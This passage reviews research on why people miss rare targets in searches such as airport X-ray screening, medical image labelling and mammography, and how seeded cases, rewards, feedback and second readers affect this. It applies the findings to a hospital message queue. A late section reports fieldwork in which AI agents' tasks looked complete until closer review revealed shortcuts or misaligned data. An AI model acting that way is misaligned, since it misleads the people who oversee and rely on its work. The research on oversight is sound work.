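A threat image projection system uses a library of X-ray images of weapons, bombs and other forbidden objects. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues studied a European airport with two libraries, one for each type of X-ray machine. Each held about 1,000 images, showing roughly 250 objects from four angles, and 60 to 65% of the images showed bombs. The airport replaced at least 10% of the images every year.

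When a passenger's bag goes through the machine, the software may merge a randomly chosen image of a forbidden object with the X-ray of the bag. It also chooses the position at random, and it has to match the image's colour and brightness to whatever overlaps it. Airports usually do this to between 1 and 4% of bags. Screeners know that the system is running but not which X-rays it has altered. If they suspect a forbidden object, they press a button.

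Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, describe how the system responds. If the screener presses the button in time, a message confirms that they found a projected image. If they don't, a message reports the miss. If they press the button when the system has projected nothing, a message tells them that nothing was projected, and staff then search the bag by hand or test it for traces of explosives. After a hit, the screener must re-inspect the X-ray without the projected image, since the bag could still contain a real weapon. The system logs each hit and miss under the screener's user ID.

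Under European Union rules, screeners who fall short of a minimum hit rate must take extra training and pass a test in interpreting X-ray images before they return to the screen, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022). In the United States, screeners whose monthly score drops below a set standard must attend remedial training, according to a 2016 Government Accountability Office report that Becker and colleagues cite. The US government treats the scores as sensitive security information, so it is hard for outsiders to tell how well the American system works.

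Airports use projected images to make threats less rare, to give screeners practice with feedback, and to measure screeners' performance. The evidence is strongest for the last use.

### What a screener's score can show

A score is useful for judging an individual screener only if another set of images would give a similar score. Researchers call this reliability and define it as the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people rather than from chance.

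Hofer and Schwaninger compared the hit rates of 333 cabin-baggage screeners on odd and even days. Over seven months, the correlation was only 0.33. For 74 checked-baggage screeners, it was 0.70 after one month and above 0.9 after six. The cabin screeners found nearly all the projected images, so there was little difference between screeners to measure. The checked-baggage images were harder. They were also complete X-rays of packed bags that experts had prepared in advance, so their difficulty did not depend on which passenger's bag the software selected.

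Splitting a record in half makes it look less reliable than it is, because each half contains fewer images. The Spearman–Brown formula corrects for this:

r₂ = k × r₁ / [1 + (k − 1) × r₁]

Here r₁ is the reliability of a score based on a certain number of images, and r₂ is the reliability with k times as many. Doubling the number of images (k = 2) raises the reliability from 0.33 to 0.50, which is still low.

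Buser and colleagues checked the formula against almost 1.2 million projected images shown to 728 screeners over four years. It predicted the growth in reliability well. They then calculated how many images a screener must see in half a year to reach a given reliability.

| Reliability | Images needed, first half-year | Images needed, last half-year | Screeners who saw too few, first half-year | Screeners who saw too few, last half-year |
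|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 93 | 189 | 16% | 53% |
| 0.8 | 159 | 324 | 25% | 82% |
| 0.9 | 357 | 728 | 52% | 100% |

Testing specialists usually accept a reliability of 0.7 for comparing groups, but recommend at least 0.8 for decisions about individuals, such as compulsory retraining. By the last half-year, four in five screeners had seen too few images to reach 0.8. The number of images needed had doubled because average hit rates had risen to around 90% and screeners' scores therefore differed less.

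The average screener saw 345 projected images in half a year, or about 58 a month. By the same formula, a score based on 58 images would have had a reliability of about 0.6 in the first half-year and 0.4 in the last. If American screeners see projected images at a similar rate, a monthly standard will often send the wrong people for retraining.

Screeners' projected-image scores did predict how well they found real objects. The airport regularly sent people through its checkpoints with forbidden items in their bags. In 1,184 of these covert tests, screeners found 79% of the items. A screener whose projected-image hit rate was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% better odds of finding the item, which would raise a 79% chance to about 85%. An earlier study by Mitroff and colleagues found a moderate correlation between projected-image and covert-test results in one set of data and none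 in another. Buser and colleagues' result deserves more weight because they had far more data, but all of it came from a single airport, so the result needs repeating elsewhere.

A high hit rate can also come from a lenient criterion. In Hofer and Schwaninger's study, the rate at which cabin screeners raised an alarm when the system had projected nothing ranged from 0% to 19%. Cabin systems cannot correct for this, because an alarm on an unaltered bag may be a false alarm or a correct response to a passenger's real knife. With checked baggage, the software can also insert complete X-rays of harmless bags. It then records false alarms as well as hits, so an airport can calculate sensitivity and criterion separately.

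### Do projected images look real?

If projected weapons look artificial, screeners might learn to spot the software's mistakes instead of weapons. In the 2022 study by Riz à Porta and colleagues, 51 screeners rated 600 projected images from an airport's machines. They judged that 24% had a visible flaw, such as a bomb that seems to pass through the solid heel of a shoe or lies at an odd angle in a tray where everything else is straight. They judged that 26% showed an implausible scene, such as a gun on top of a small purse, where no attacker would put it. In all, 34% of images had at least one of these problems. The share was 65% when the software had projected the object onto loose items in a tray and 8% when it had projected the object onto a bag.

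Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, then measured how much these flaws helped screeners find the objects. They asked 83 other screeners to search the same X-rays, with and without the projected objects. Screeners found objects at an odd angle about 6.5 percentage points more often. Only about one image in six had this flaw, so removing it would raise the airport's overall miss rate from 11.7% to 12.8%. Objects that seemed to pass through other things were no easier to find, perhaps because a screener notices the problem only after noticing the object.

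The choice of bag distorted the scores more than the flaws did. When the researchers left out bags with simple contents, the detection rate was about 10 points lower. Someone smuggling a bomb would presumably choose a cluttered bag, so a screener who finds 90% of projected images should not expect to find 90% of real threats. The scores are still useful for comparing screeners or tracking changes over time, because the easy bags raise everyone's scores.

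### Do screeners find more real weapons?

Projected images make threats more common, but still rare. At the airport Buser and colleagues studied, the system added an image to 2.9% of X-rays. If it used each image in the library equally often, guns appeared in only 0.3 to 0.4% of X-rays and knives in 0.4 to 0.7%. Real attackers appear far less often than that, so the increase should improve detection substantially if Mitroff and Biggs's logarithmic curve holds. But in the experiments with tools and simulated bags, volunteers still missed 30 to 40% of targets at 1 to 2% prevalence.

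The benefit for training is also uncertain. Average hit rates at the airport rose over the four years. The practice may have improved the screeners' detection, but they may instead have recognised images they had seen before, or the airport may have hired better people. Buser and colleagues could not separate these explanations.

The airport studies described so far did not compare how well screeners find real weapons with and without projected images, which would be necessary to settle the question. Becker and colleagues cite research by Catchpole and colleagues that comes closer. It found that threat detection was higher at airports that had adopted the system than at airports that had not. Screeners also reported that projected images made the work more engaging. Becker and colleagues give no figures for the difference in detection, and airports that adopted the system early may also have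 had better equipment or training.

### Bursts and scattered seeds in the laboratory

Laboratory researchers can compare searches with and without seeded cases, as Wolfe and colleagues did in a 2007 experiment that Becker and colleagues describe. Volunteers searched images for guns and knives, which seldom appeared, and received no feedback. Halfway through, the researchers inserted a burst of trials in which half of the images contained a weapon. After each answer in the burst, the image stayed on the screen with any weapon circled in red, and a message told the volunteer whether they had found it. The burst reduced the low-prevalence effect in the rest of the session. Its guns and knives differed from those in the rest of the session, so seeds do not have to be exact copies of the real targets.

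A burst interrupts the real work, so Becker and colleagues tested whether scattered seeds would work as well. They asked 102 students to look for a T among Ls in displays of 12 letters. Each student searched one block of 250 displays, 10% of which contained a T, and another block with 50 seeded displays added. Half the students got the seeds in a burst, and half of those seeds contained a T. The other students got seeds scattered at random, all of which contained a T. The students learned the right answer only on seeded displays.

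Both methods raised the hit rate on the real displays by about the same amount, and false alarms stayed below 2.2% throughout. The students also took longer to answer "no" (3.0 seconds on average, compared with 2.8 without seeds).

This was a much higher rate of seeding than airports use. The scattered seeds raised the share of displays with a target from 10% to 25%, whereas projection at airports leaves threats at a few per cent. Reaching 25% in the hospital's queue would take about 320 seeds for every 1,000 real cases.

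The next experiment tested whether seeds of one kind help people find targets of another. 160 students looked for either a T or an O among Ls and Qs. Each target appeared in 10% of the 150 real displays, and the researchers varied how many of the 50 seeds contained each one. The table shows how much the hit rate for a target rose compared with a block without seeds, measured in standard deviations of the change across students.

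| Seeds containing this target (of 50) | Average gain in hit rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | −0.16 |
| 10 | 0.25 |
| 25 | 0.70 |
| 40 | 0.60 |
| 50 | 0.82 |

Students who saw 50 seeded Ts became better at finding Ts but not Os, and seeding 50 Os likewise improved only the detection of Os. Detection of the unseeded target fell slightly, but this could easily be due to chance. Ten seeds produced a small, barely significant gain.

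### What the seeds change

Becker and colleagues then tracked the eyes of 32 students as they searched displays of 24 letters. One of the two targets appeared in 80% of the seeds, and the other appeared in the remaining 20%. Students found 68% of the targets in the real displays without seeds and 76% with them. The share of targets they never looked at fell from 17.8% to 12.5%, while the share they looked at but failed to report did not reliably change.

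The seeds did not make the students search more thoroughly. On displays without a target, they looked at about 16 or 17 of the 24 letters before answering "no", with or without seeds. But the seeds did change the order in which they looked. Students started with the round letters if most of the seeds had contained an O, and with the Ls if most had contained a T. This preference lasted for about the first 12 letters they looked at.

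The order matters because these students usually stopped with seven or eight letters unseen. Seeds made them look earlier at letters resembling the seeded target, so they were more likely to reach it before giving up. This left less time for other letters, which would explain why seeds did not help with a target that never appeared in them. In the other three experiments, which used smaller displays, students took a little longer to answer "no", so seeds may sometimes also make a search more thorough.

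In the last experiment, 81 students searched for the same two targets, but 38 of them got no feedback on seeded displays. Across both groups, seeds raised the hit rate from 68.7% to 74.4%. Most of the gain was for the target used in 80% of the seeds, whose hit rate rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. The gain did not differ reliably between the groups, so seeds seem to work mainly by making a target more common.

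Becker and colleagues still recommend feedback, partly because students who received it found more targets overall (75.1%, compared with 68.0%). But that average includes the block without seeds, in which nobody received feedback, so part of the gap may reflect differences between the groups. They also note that only the feedback group improved at finding the less common seeded target, but that result is significant only on a one-sided test, which assumes that seeds cannot do harm. A better reason is that students missed about 30% of the seeded targets when nobody pointed them out, and a target that goes unnoticed cannot make targets seem more common.

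Hits rose in all four experiments without a reliable change in false alarms, so Becker and colleagues suggest that seeds may increase sensitivity. However, the false-alarm rates were too low to prove this. If a more lenient criterion alone had raised hits from 69% to 74%, a false-alarm rate of 1% would have risen only to about 1.5%, or less than one extra false alarm per student. The eye-tracking results are stronger evidence, because the students' gain came from looking at more of the targets rather than from accepting weaker evidence once they had looked.

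### Seeded cases in a labelling operation

Companies that label data for AI systems also use seeded cases, which they call gold-standard items, to check and correct their workers. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment on whether the mix of positive and negative gold-standard items affects how people label the other items. The experiment ran on DiagnosUs, a platform where people compete for small prizes by labelling medical images. The task was to identify blast cells, as in Lyu and colleagues' experiment.

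The 290 labellers were in four groups. In two groups, 20% of the seeded images showed a blast cell, and in the other two, 50% did. Within each pair, one group answered yes or no, and the other used a slider to give the probability that the cell was a blast. A third of all images were seeded, and labellers learned the right answer only on those. In every group, 20% of the remaining images showed a blast cell. There was no time limit. Only performance on the seeded images counted towards the prizes, which ranged from $1 to $30.

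When 20% of the seeds were positive, individual labellers missed 35 to 40% of the blast cells in the other images and wrongly flagged 10 to 15% of the non-blast cells. When half of the seeds were positive, they missed fewer blast cells but raised more false alarms, and the two error rates were much closer. This happened with both kinds of answer.

This looks like a more lenient criterion rather than better discrimination. Suppose a labeller misses 37% of blast cells and wrongly flags 12% of other cells, which gives a discrimination score (d′) of about 1.5 and a criterion (c) of 0.4. If balanced seeds lower c to 0 and leave d′ unchanged, both error rates become about 23%. In 1,000 images with 200 blast cells, the labeller would find 29 more blast cells and raise about 85 more false alarms, or three for each extra blast cell found. In a queue with 10 genuine conflicts among 1,000 cases, the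 same shift would add about 70 false alarms for each extra conflict found.

Several things changed together in the groups with balanced seeds. The share of blast cells rose only modestly, from 20% to 30% of all the images a labeller saw. The feedback and the incentives changed more. Half of the corrections now concerned blast cells, and a labeller who wanted a prize no longer had any reason to lean towards "no". The experiment shows that a platform can shift people's criterion by changing the seeds, but it doesn't show which of these changes was responsible.

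### Combining and correcting the labels

Platforms usually collect several answers for each image, but combining them does not always correct a shared tendency to say "no". Epping and colleagues reanalysed data from students who judged the same kind of image at 10% prevalence. Individually, the students missed 51% of blast cells. Combining the answers of three, five or seven students increased the miss rate, since a majority vote magnifies an error that most voters make.

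In the field experiment, the researchers combined nine answers per image. When 20% of the seeds were positive, the combined yes-or-no answers missed 28% of blast cells. Averaging nine probabilities gave a much lower miss rate, probably because the average reflects reviewers' doubts, which are lost in yes-or-no answers.

Probabilities also allow a correction that yes-or-no answers do not. Epping and colleagues used this formula:

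ln[f(p) / (1 − f(p))] = α × ln[p / (1 − p)] + β

Here p is the probability the labeller gave and f(p) is the corrected one. The platform fits α and β to the seeds, whose true answers it knows. β moves all the probabilities up or down, and α makes them more or less extreme. With α = 1 and β = 1, for example, a judgment of 30% becomes 54%, which turns a "no" into a "yes".

When the researchers corrected each labeller separately, misses in the 20% condition rose to about 58% and false alarms fell to about 3%. Epping and colleagues suggest that the correction can overshoot because each person sees few seeds. A labeller who completed the minimum of 200 images would have seen about 67 seeds, only 13 of them with a blast cell. But even a perfect correction would increase misses here, because a cut-off at a true probability of 50% is the most accurate criterion, which is strict at low prevalence.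 For a labeller with a d′ of 1.5 at 20% prevalence, that criterion gives 57% misses and 5% false alarms, close to the observed result.

Correcting the combined judgment worked much better. The average of nine corrected judgments was still far too low for many blast cells. Among images with an average between 29% and 43%, about three-quarters were blasts. Applying the formula again to the averages moved many of these images above 50%. Misses fell to about 9%, and false alarms were about 3%.

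Epping and colleagues also trained image-recognition models on each set of labels. The models' errors largely followed the same pattern as the labellers'. Models trained on the yes-or-no labels from the 20% condition missed 24% of blast cells, slightly fewer than the labels did. Models trained on the twice-corrected labels missed the fewest in that condition.

These results come from one preprint about one task, and two of the researchers are affiliated with Centaur Labs, a company that works on data for medical AI. The lowest error rates also required nine people per image. A hospital with one reviewer per image could ask for a probability instead of a yes or no, but it would have no group average to correct.

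### Seeds for a reviewer of messages

For a hospital, the most useful finding is that seeds have to resemble the cases the reviewer is looking for. If every seed involves a paramedic and a collapsed patient, the reviewer may get quicker at noticing words such as "unconscious" but no better at noticing other genuine conflicts, such as a message from a patient's sister who fears he is about to be discharged to a violent partner and asks where he will be staying. Seeds should therefore cover every kind of genuine conflict the hospital can foresee. Becker and colleagues suggest that a varied set might also help people find other members of the same broad category, such as "weapons", but this is untested. If a varied set doesn't have this effect, seeds will do little to help reviewers notice conflicts nobody foresaw.

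The hospital can insert test cases more easily than an airport checkpoint can. Cabin baggage screeners can see the real bag, so the system has to add an image of a weapon to the image of whatever bag is on the belt. The hospital's reviewer never sees the sender, so the hospital can prepare complete cases in advance and check them for mistakes, as airports do for checked baggage. It can also include false conflicts to measure both error rates. Old cases with the names changed would probably be more convincing than invented ones. The Boston radiologists did not notice test mammograms that researchers had added to their work under false names.

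With feedback on seeds, reviewers would also learn about some of their misses, which normally go unnoticed. Judging by the labelling experiment, they would probably become more willing to report conflicts, and the hospital would have to accept more false alarms.

Buser and colleagues describe another risk of seeding, at airports. Screeners who see threats only as projected images may assume that a bag is safe once the system indicates that it projected nothing. Similarly, a reviewer who has seen 50 seeded emergencies and no real one may treat every emergency as a test. If the software then shows that a case was not a seed, the reviewer might conclude that the conflict was false. Airports can counter this assumption with covert tests, which place a real object in the bag, so the projection system has nothing to report. A hospital could do the same by having a colleague send a test message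 through the ordinary channel.

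## What else reduces misses, and at what cost?

Besides seeding the queue, researchers have tried changing how people search, what they are rewarded for, who does the work, and how many people look at each case. Attempts to force a more thorough search have mostly failed. A second reviewer or a stronger incentive to report targets can reduce misses, but usually adds labour, false alarms or both.

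### Forcing a longer search

Making people wait before they answer, so that they don't stop searching too soon, has had mixed results in reducing misses of rare targets. Wolfe and colleagues tried it with volunteers in 2007, and Becker and colleagues report that the low-prevalence effect persisted. A delay did remove the effect in a very easy kind of search, like finding a horizontal line among vertical ones, where most misses seem to be hasty key presses.

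Kunar, Rich and Wolfe (2010), in *Spatial and temporal separation fails to counteract the effects of low prevalence*, divided the search into smaller parts. Volunteers saw half of the items first and the other half a second later, either in a separate area or mixed in with the first half. Neither version helped. Other researchers used an eye tracker to show people, while they searched, which parts of the display they had not yet looked at. People did not search more thoroughly and the low-prevalence effect did not shrink, even though this feedback should directly prevent a searcher from overlooking a target. Telling people about the effect did not eliminate it either, according to Celani and Guevara Pinto (2024) in *Manipulating Processing Biases to Mitigate the Low Prevalence Effect*.

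People found more targets overall when they knew they were being video recorded, but they still missed a larger share of rare targets than of common ones. A psychologist trying to explain that gap would count this as a failure, but an employer might not, because people missed fewer targets. Staff may well object to being recorded, though, and the benefit could fade once they get used to it.

*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (Peltier and Becker, 2017) reviews the seven experiments in which Wolfe and colleagues tried to reduce the effect. It reports that only the bursts of common targets with feedback raised the hit rate for rare targets, and that these bursts also raised false alarms.

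### Naming the most suspicious item

Taylor, Hilchey and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy*, asked people to pick the item in each display that looked most like the target, whether or not a target was there. In three experiments with 41, 40 and 44 adults, people given ordinary instructions missed rare targets much more often than common ones. With the new instructions, called similarity search, the difference was too small to detect. One likely reason is that people couldn't answer "nothing here", so they had no reason to give up early or demand strong evidence.

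The drawback is that people pick an item in every display. An airport using this method would have to check a suspicious object in every bag, and Becker and colleagues note that nobody would want to wait in that queue. Someone still has to decide whether the most suspicious item is a threat.

Gillies and Kosovicheva added that decision in *Reducing The Low Prevalence Effect*. Their volunteers searched for a T among shapes that were nearly Ts and clicked on the most T-like one. Some also had to say whether it was a true T, and these volunteers were less likely to accept a real T when real Ts were rare. The researchers found the same pattern when people watched videos of road traffic, clicked on the most hazardous location and then said whether a driver would need to respond to it. People located the hazards equally well at both levels of prevalence, but they more often said no response was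 needed when hazards were rare.

These experiments separate early quitting from a strict criterion, two causes of misses that occur together in ordinary searches. Similarity search addresses early quitting by getting people to the right item, but it doesn't change their strict criterion. The hospital could use the first half of the method by asking reviewers to highlight the passage that most suggests a conflict before they dismiss a case. Reviewers would probably read more of the message, but judging by the road videos, some would highlight the right sentence and still dismiss the case.

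### Rewards

When targets are rare and misses are as bad as false alarms, reviewers make fewer errors overall if they require stronger evidence before reporting a target. One possible remedy is therefore to change the rewards and penalties. In 2009, Navalpakkam and colleagues asked volunteers to search for a line of a particular tilt, and detection of rare targets recovered when they rewarded correct answers and penalised misses. Two later teams obtained contradictory results.

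Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent (2023), in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, tested rewards in a task closer to baggage screening. Volunteers had to remember three possible targets and had limited time to respond to each display, which contained at most one of them. In one experiment the rarer targets earned more points, and in another all three earned the same. The researchers recruited 36 people online for each experiment and paid them £4, and the points bought entries in a £25 lottery. When rare targets earned more points, people found them faster and missed fewer of them than when all targets earned the same. Rarity still affected performance more than reward did, which is perhaps unsurprising with such small stakes.

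"Rare" has a narrower meaning in this experiment than in most of the others. It refers to how often each target appeared among the displays that contained one. The experiment therefore shows that rewards affect which target people prioritize, but it is weaker evidence about people who expect to find nothing at all. For the hospital, extra credit for emergencies might help reviewers notice emergencies among other genuine conflicts without making them more willing to believe that a conflict is genuine.

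Paying people for hits will also tend to increase false alarms, unless the payment makes them look more carefully. In practice, an employer can reward or penalise only the answers it can check, which in most queues are those on seeded cases.

### False feedback and honest encouragement

An employer could tell reviewers that they are missing too many targets instead of paying them to avoid misses. In a 2012 study by Schwark and colleagues, when volunteers correctly called a display empty, they were falsely told 20% of the time that they had missed a target. The volunteers then found more of the real targets but also raised more false alarms. They were also earning and losing points, so the false feedback may not have been the only cause.

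Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota ran a test without points in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. They asked 60 people with no medical training to search 500 mammograms, 20 of which (4%) contained a cancer the researchers had pasted in. After each of the first four blocks of images, one group read that most people miss 20% of cancers and that its own members were each missing about 40%. A second group read that they were missing about 16.5%, and a third got no feedback. The figures were invented and the same for everyone in a group.

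People who were told they were doing badly missed fewer cancers than the group without feedback, by about 1.6 times the standard deviation between people, but their false alarms rose by about 1.3 standard deviations. Their d′ did not reliably change, so the feedback mainly made their criterion more lenient, although they also took longer to decide that an image was clear. Praise changed neither misses nor false alarms. People who were praised rated their own effort at 4.5 out of 5, compared with 3.8 in the group that received bad news, so reported effort was a poor guide to how many cancers people found.

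The researchers then tried to reduce misses and false alarms together. They told 20 new volunteers that they were missing 40% of cancers and wrongly flagging 15 to 18% of the clear images, when most people wrongly flagged 5%. Compared with 20 people who had no feedback, these volunteers made more false alarms and did not reliably miss fewer cancers. Perhaps the invented miss rate worried them more than the invented false-alarm rate.

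Even if false feedback worked better, it would be hard to justify at work. A laboratory volunteer believes the false figure for one session, but a reviewer would have to believe it for months, and could reasonably lose confidence, seek unnecessary retraining or leave. If colleagues compared their figures, they would discover the deception and stop trusting true feedback, including the results of seeded cases. False alarms would also harm patients. The Warwick researchers point out that women recalled unnecessarily can remain anxious for up to a year, and may delay or decline later screening. Seeded cases don't require such deception, because staff can know that the hospital uses them.

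The same team also tested honest encouragement, with 20 people in each group. In a search for a T among Ls, people who first signed a pledge to do their best missed fewer targets than people who signed nothing, without a reliable change in false alarms. The pledge made no detectable difference in the mammogram search. In the last experiment, everyone first read a passage about breast screening. One version was neutral, and the other described what a wrong diagnosis can do to a patient and urged readers to search as well as they could. People who read the second version missed fewer cancers (by about 0.9 standard deviations), without a reliable rise in false alarms.

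This measure is cheap and harmless, so an employer could reasonably try it. But the groups were small, the researchers had not registered their analysis in advance, and the volunteers were not professionals, who presumably already know why their work matters. None of these experiments included a condition with common targets, so they show that people missed fewer cancers at 4% prevalence, but not that the gap between rare and common targets narrowed. The benefit may also wear off, since the volunteers read the passage once before a single session, and a reviewer would need the effect to last for a year.

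### Choosing the reviewers

People differ greatly in how well they find rare targets. In an earlier study that Peltier and Becker cite, 3 of 40 volunteers found none of the rare targets and 8 found all of them. An employer might therefore gain more by choosing people who are good at finding rare targets than by trying to improve its current reviewers.

Peltier and Becker examined whether a short test could identify people who miss fewer rare targets. They asked 141 students to search for a T among 24 shapes, once with a T in 10% of displays and once with a T in 50%. The students found 40% of the Ts when they were rare and 58% when they were common. They also took tests of visual memory, sustained attention and how quickly they could shift attention, and filled in a personality questionnaire. The whole battery took about an hour.

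Five measures together accounted for 52% of the variation in students' scores (hits minus false alarms) on the low-prevalence search. The score on the 50%-prevalence search was by far the best predictor, and the others were visual memory, sustained attention, attention shifting and introversion. None of the five was associated with significantly more false alarms, and students who scored well on the 50%-prevalence search or the memory test made fewer. Selecting people on these measures therefore seems to find those with higher sensitivity, whereas rewards and false feedback mostly shift the criterion.

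Most of the predictive power comes from the 50% search. Its correlation with the low-prevalence score was 0.67, so it accounts for about 45% of the variation by itself. Suppose an employer tests many applicants and hires the half who score higher on this search. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the top half is 0.8 standard deviations above the mean. The students' low-prevalence scores had a standard deviation of about 21 percentage points, so hiring on the 50% search alone should raise the average low-prevalence score by 0.8 × 0.67 × 21, or about 11 points, from 40% to 51%. Using all five measures would add only about one more point, which hardly justifies rejecting applicants for being sociable.

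This estimate is probably too optimistic for real hiring. The test and the job were the same task at different prevalences, the researchers did not check their formula on a new group of people, and training might reduce the differences between professionals. The approach is still practical because a test with many targets is short. The 50% search needed only 54 displays. The hospital could give applicants a set of old cases, half of them genuine conflicts, and see who can tell the genuine conflicts from the rest. Nobody has tested whether the result would predict performance in a queue where 1% of cases are genuine.

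### Adding reviewers

Many European breast-screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram. The benefit depends on how the programme combines their answers and on whether the two radiologists miss the same cases.

Suppose each reviewer catches 70% of genuine conflicts and flags 2% of false ones, and their errors are independent. If a case goes forward when either of two reviewers flags it, a genuine conflict is lost only when both miss it. That happens 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time, so together they catch 91%. Both dismiss a false conflict 0.98 × 0.98 ≈ 96% of the time, so the false-alarm rate rises to about 4%. The table shows the results of this and other rules for the queue of 10 genuine and 990 false conflicts.

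| Rule | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Hits (of 10) | False alarms (of 990) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 70% | 2% | 7.0 | 20 |
| Two, either flags | 91% | 4% | 9.1 | 39 |
| Two, both must flag | 49% | 0.04% | 4.9 | 0.4 |
| Three, any one flags | 97% | 6% | 9.7 | 58 |
| Three, majority | 78% | 0.1% | 7.8 | 1 |

A single reviewer could also accept 4% false alarms by becoming more lenient. These rates imply a d′ of about 2.6, at which the more lenient reviewer would catch about 79% of genuine conflicts. Adding a second reviewer raises this to 91% for the same number of false alarms, so greater leniency alone doesn't explain the gain. The second reviewer does 1,000 extra readings to find about two more conflicts, or nearly 500 readings for each.

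Majority votes are riskier. If each of three independent reviewers has a hit rate of h, the chance that at least two of them flag a genuine conflict is 3h²(1 − h) + h³. Subtracting h gives the gain over a single reviewer:

gain = h(1 − h)(2h − 1)

Majority voting lowers the hit rate whenever h is below one half. Three reviewers who each catch 40% of genuine conflicts catch only 35% by majority vote. The vote suppresses any answer that fewer than half of reviewers give, so it reduces false alarms but also loses hits, as with the students' labels of blast cells.

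All these figures assume that reviewers make errors independently, which is less likely when prevalence is low. Two people who review the same queue both learn that nearly every case is false, so both start to require strong evidence. They still catch the obvious conflicts, but both are likely to dismiss the subtle ones. Suppose five of the ten genuine conflicts are obvious and five are subtle, and each reviewer has a 95% chance of catching an obvious one and a 45% chance of catching a subtle one. Each reviewer still catches 70% on average. But two reviewers under the "either flags" rule catch 85% instead of 91%, and a majority of three catches 71%, hardly better than one person.

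*Errors in visual search* reports that misses may be almost entirely random when targets are clearly visible, whereas people miss more of the hard-to-see ones consistently. A second look should catch many of the random misses, but catching the consistent ones requires a reviewer who looks for something different. Hadjipanayi and colleagues cite experiments by Menneer and colleagues in which searchers missed fewer rare targets when each looked for one type than when one person looked for every type.

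Experiments have not settled how much a second searcher helps. In 2021, Kunar, Watson and Taylor-Phillips found that double reading reduced misses in a low-prevalence search. Researchers disagree about the 2007 experiment by Wolfe and colleagues. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* lists it as a success for double reading, while Becker and colleagues list it as a failure. Both could be right if pairs miss fewer rare targets than individuals do but still miss rare targets more often than common ones. The benefit may also depend on how the pair works. Peltier and Becker describe the 2007 pairs as searching together, and people who work together are less independent than people who read separately. People may also take less care when they know a colleague will check the same case.

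*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that seeding test cases led to more hits but nearly tripled false alarms, to about 20%, and did not improve sensitivity over using a second reader. This result favours the second reader if an organisation can use only one of the two, though seeded cases need far less labour.

### Sorting the cases first

Dividing the queue can also make targets more common. If software can pick out the cases most likely to be real targets, reviewers of that group will see targets more often without any inserted cases, and the organisation can concentrate its second readers there.

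The best evidence that this can work comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. Two radiologists read the mammograms with the highest scores, and one read the rest. Screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the standard group, with almost the same rate of false alarms (1.5% and 1.4%). Radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI group.

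The trial's final results appeared in *The Lancet* in early 2026. They cover interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next screening round, and so include the cancers that screening missed. The AI group had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women, and the standard group had 1.76. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial met its goal of showing that AI-supported screening was not appreciably worse. Screening caught 80.5% of all cancers with AI and 73.8% without.

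MASAI cannot show how much of the improvement came from changing prevalence, because radiologists in the AI group also saw the risk scores and marks, and either could have helped them find cancers. Marks can also do harm. Patterson and Kunar (2024) note in *The message matters* that computer aids help readers when accurate but increase both misses and false alarms when they fail.

The cancers most at risk of being missed in such a system are those that the software scores as low-risk. In MASAI, one radiologist still read these mammograms, but standard screening uses two. The radiologist also had reason to expect no cancer, because it was rarer in this group than in screening as a whole and the software had already given a low score.

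The same would happen in the hospital's queue. Suppose software sorts the 1,000 cases into a high-risk group of 100 with 8 conflicts and a low-risk group of 900 with 2. Prevalence rises from 1% to 8% in the first group and falls to 0.2% in the second. If reviewers catch 70% of conflicts in the unsorted queue, they might catch 85% in the high-risk group and 50% in the low-risk one. They would then find 7.8 conflicts on average instead of 7. But if the hospital saved labour by closing the low-risk cases unread, it would find only 6.8, fewer than without sorting. It would also struggle to notice the loss, because a random check of 90 low-risk cases would contain neither conflict about four times in five.

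## Do people who oversee automated systems miss rare faults?

People who check the work of AI systems miss many faults and are often confident about the work they pass. Recent studies show this for people who use AI coding agents, but none of them compared rare faults with common ones. Older research on automation and work in economics give reasons to expect more misses when faults are rare.

### Trusting a system that is usually right

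Automation complacency means checking an automated system less because it has usually been right. For example, it could add to the low-prevalence effect when a radiologist reads a mammogram that software has scored as low-risk.

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research on complacency in 2010 and concluded that it occurs when other tasks compete for a person's attention, as when a pilot flies by hand while an automatic system monitors the engines. Complacency affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not remove it. The volunteers who searched for tools and guns had no other task and no machine to rely on, but they still missed a larger share of rare targets than of common ones.

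At work, it is hard to separate the effect of errors being rare from the effect of trusting the system. If a system makes errors in 1% of cases, the person checking it faces a prevalence of 1%. Making the system more reliable lowers that prevalence and also gives people more reason to trust it. An experiment could separate the effects by keeping the share of errors constant and telling only some participants that a reliable machine had already checked the cases.

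In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh argue that highly reliable AI agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones, because people become complacent. They did their fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory where scientists test how well agents perform ordinary research tasks. The scientists examine the results and logs afterwards instead of watching the agents continuously, so the fieldwork does not measure how attention changes as agents improve.

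It better supports another of their claims, that people can intervene effectively only if they understand the system's limits, can see what it is doing, have real control over it and can act in time. In the laboratory, some tasks looked complete until a closer review showed that the agent had taken a shortcut or used misaligned data. Similarly, if the hospital's system escalates a message without the patient's consent record, the reviewer may make a mistake that looks like complacency but is caused by missing information.

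### Responding to alarms that are mostly false

Someone at the hospital who audited the 99,000 messages that the system did not escalate would find only 2 missed conflicts, and would have good reason to become complacent. The reviewer of the 1,000 escalated cases may instead come to trust the system's flags too little, because 99% of them are false.

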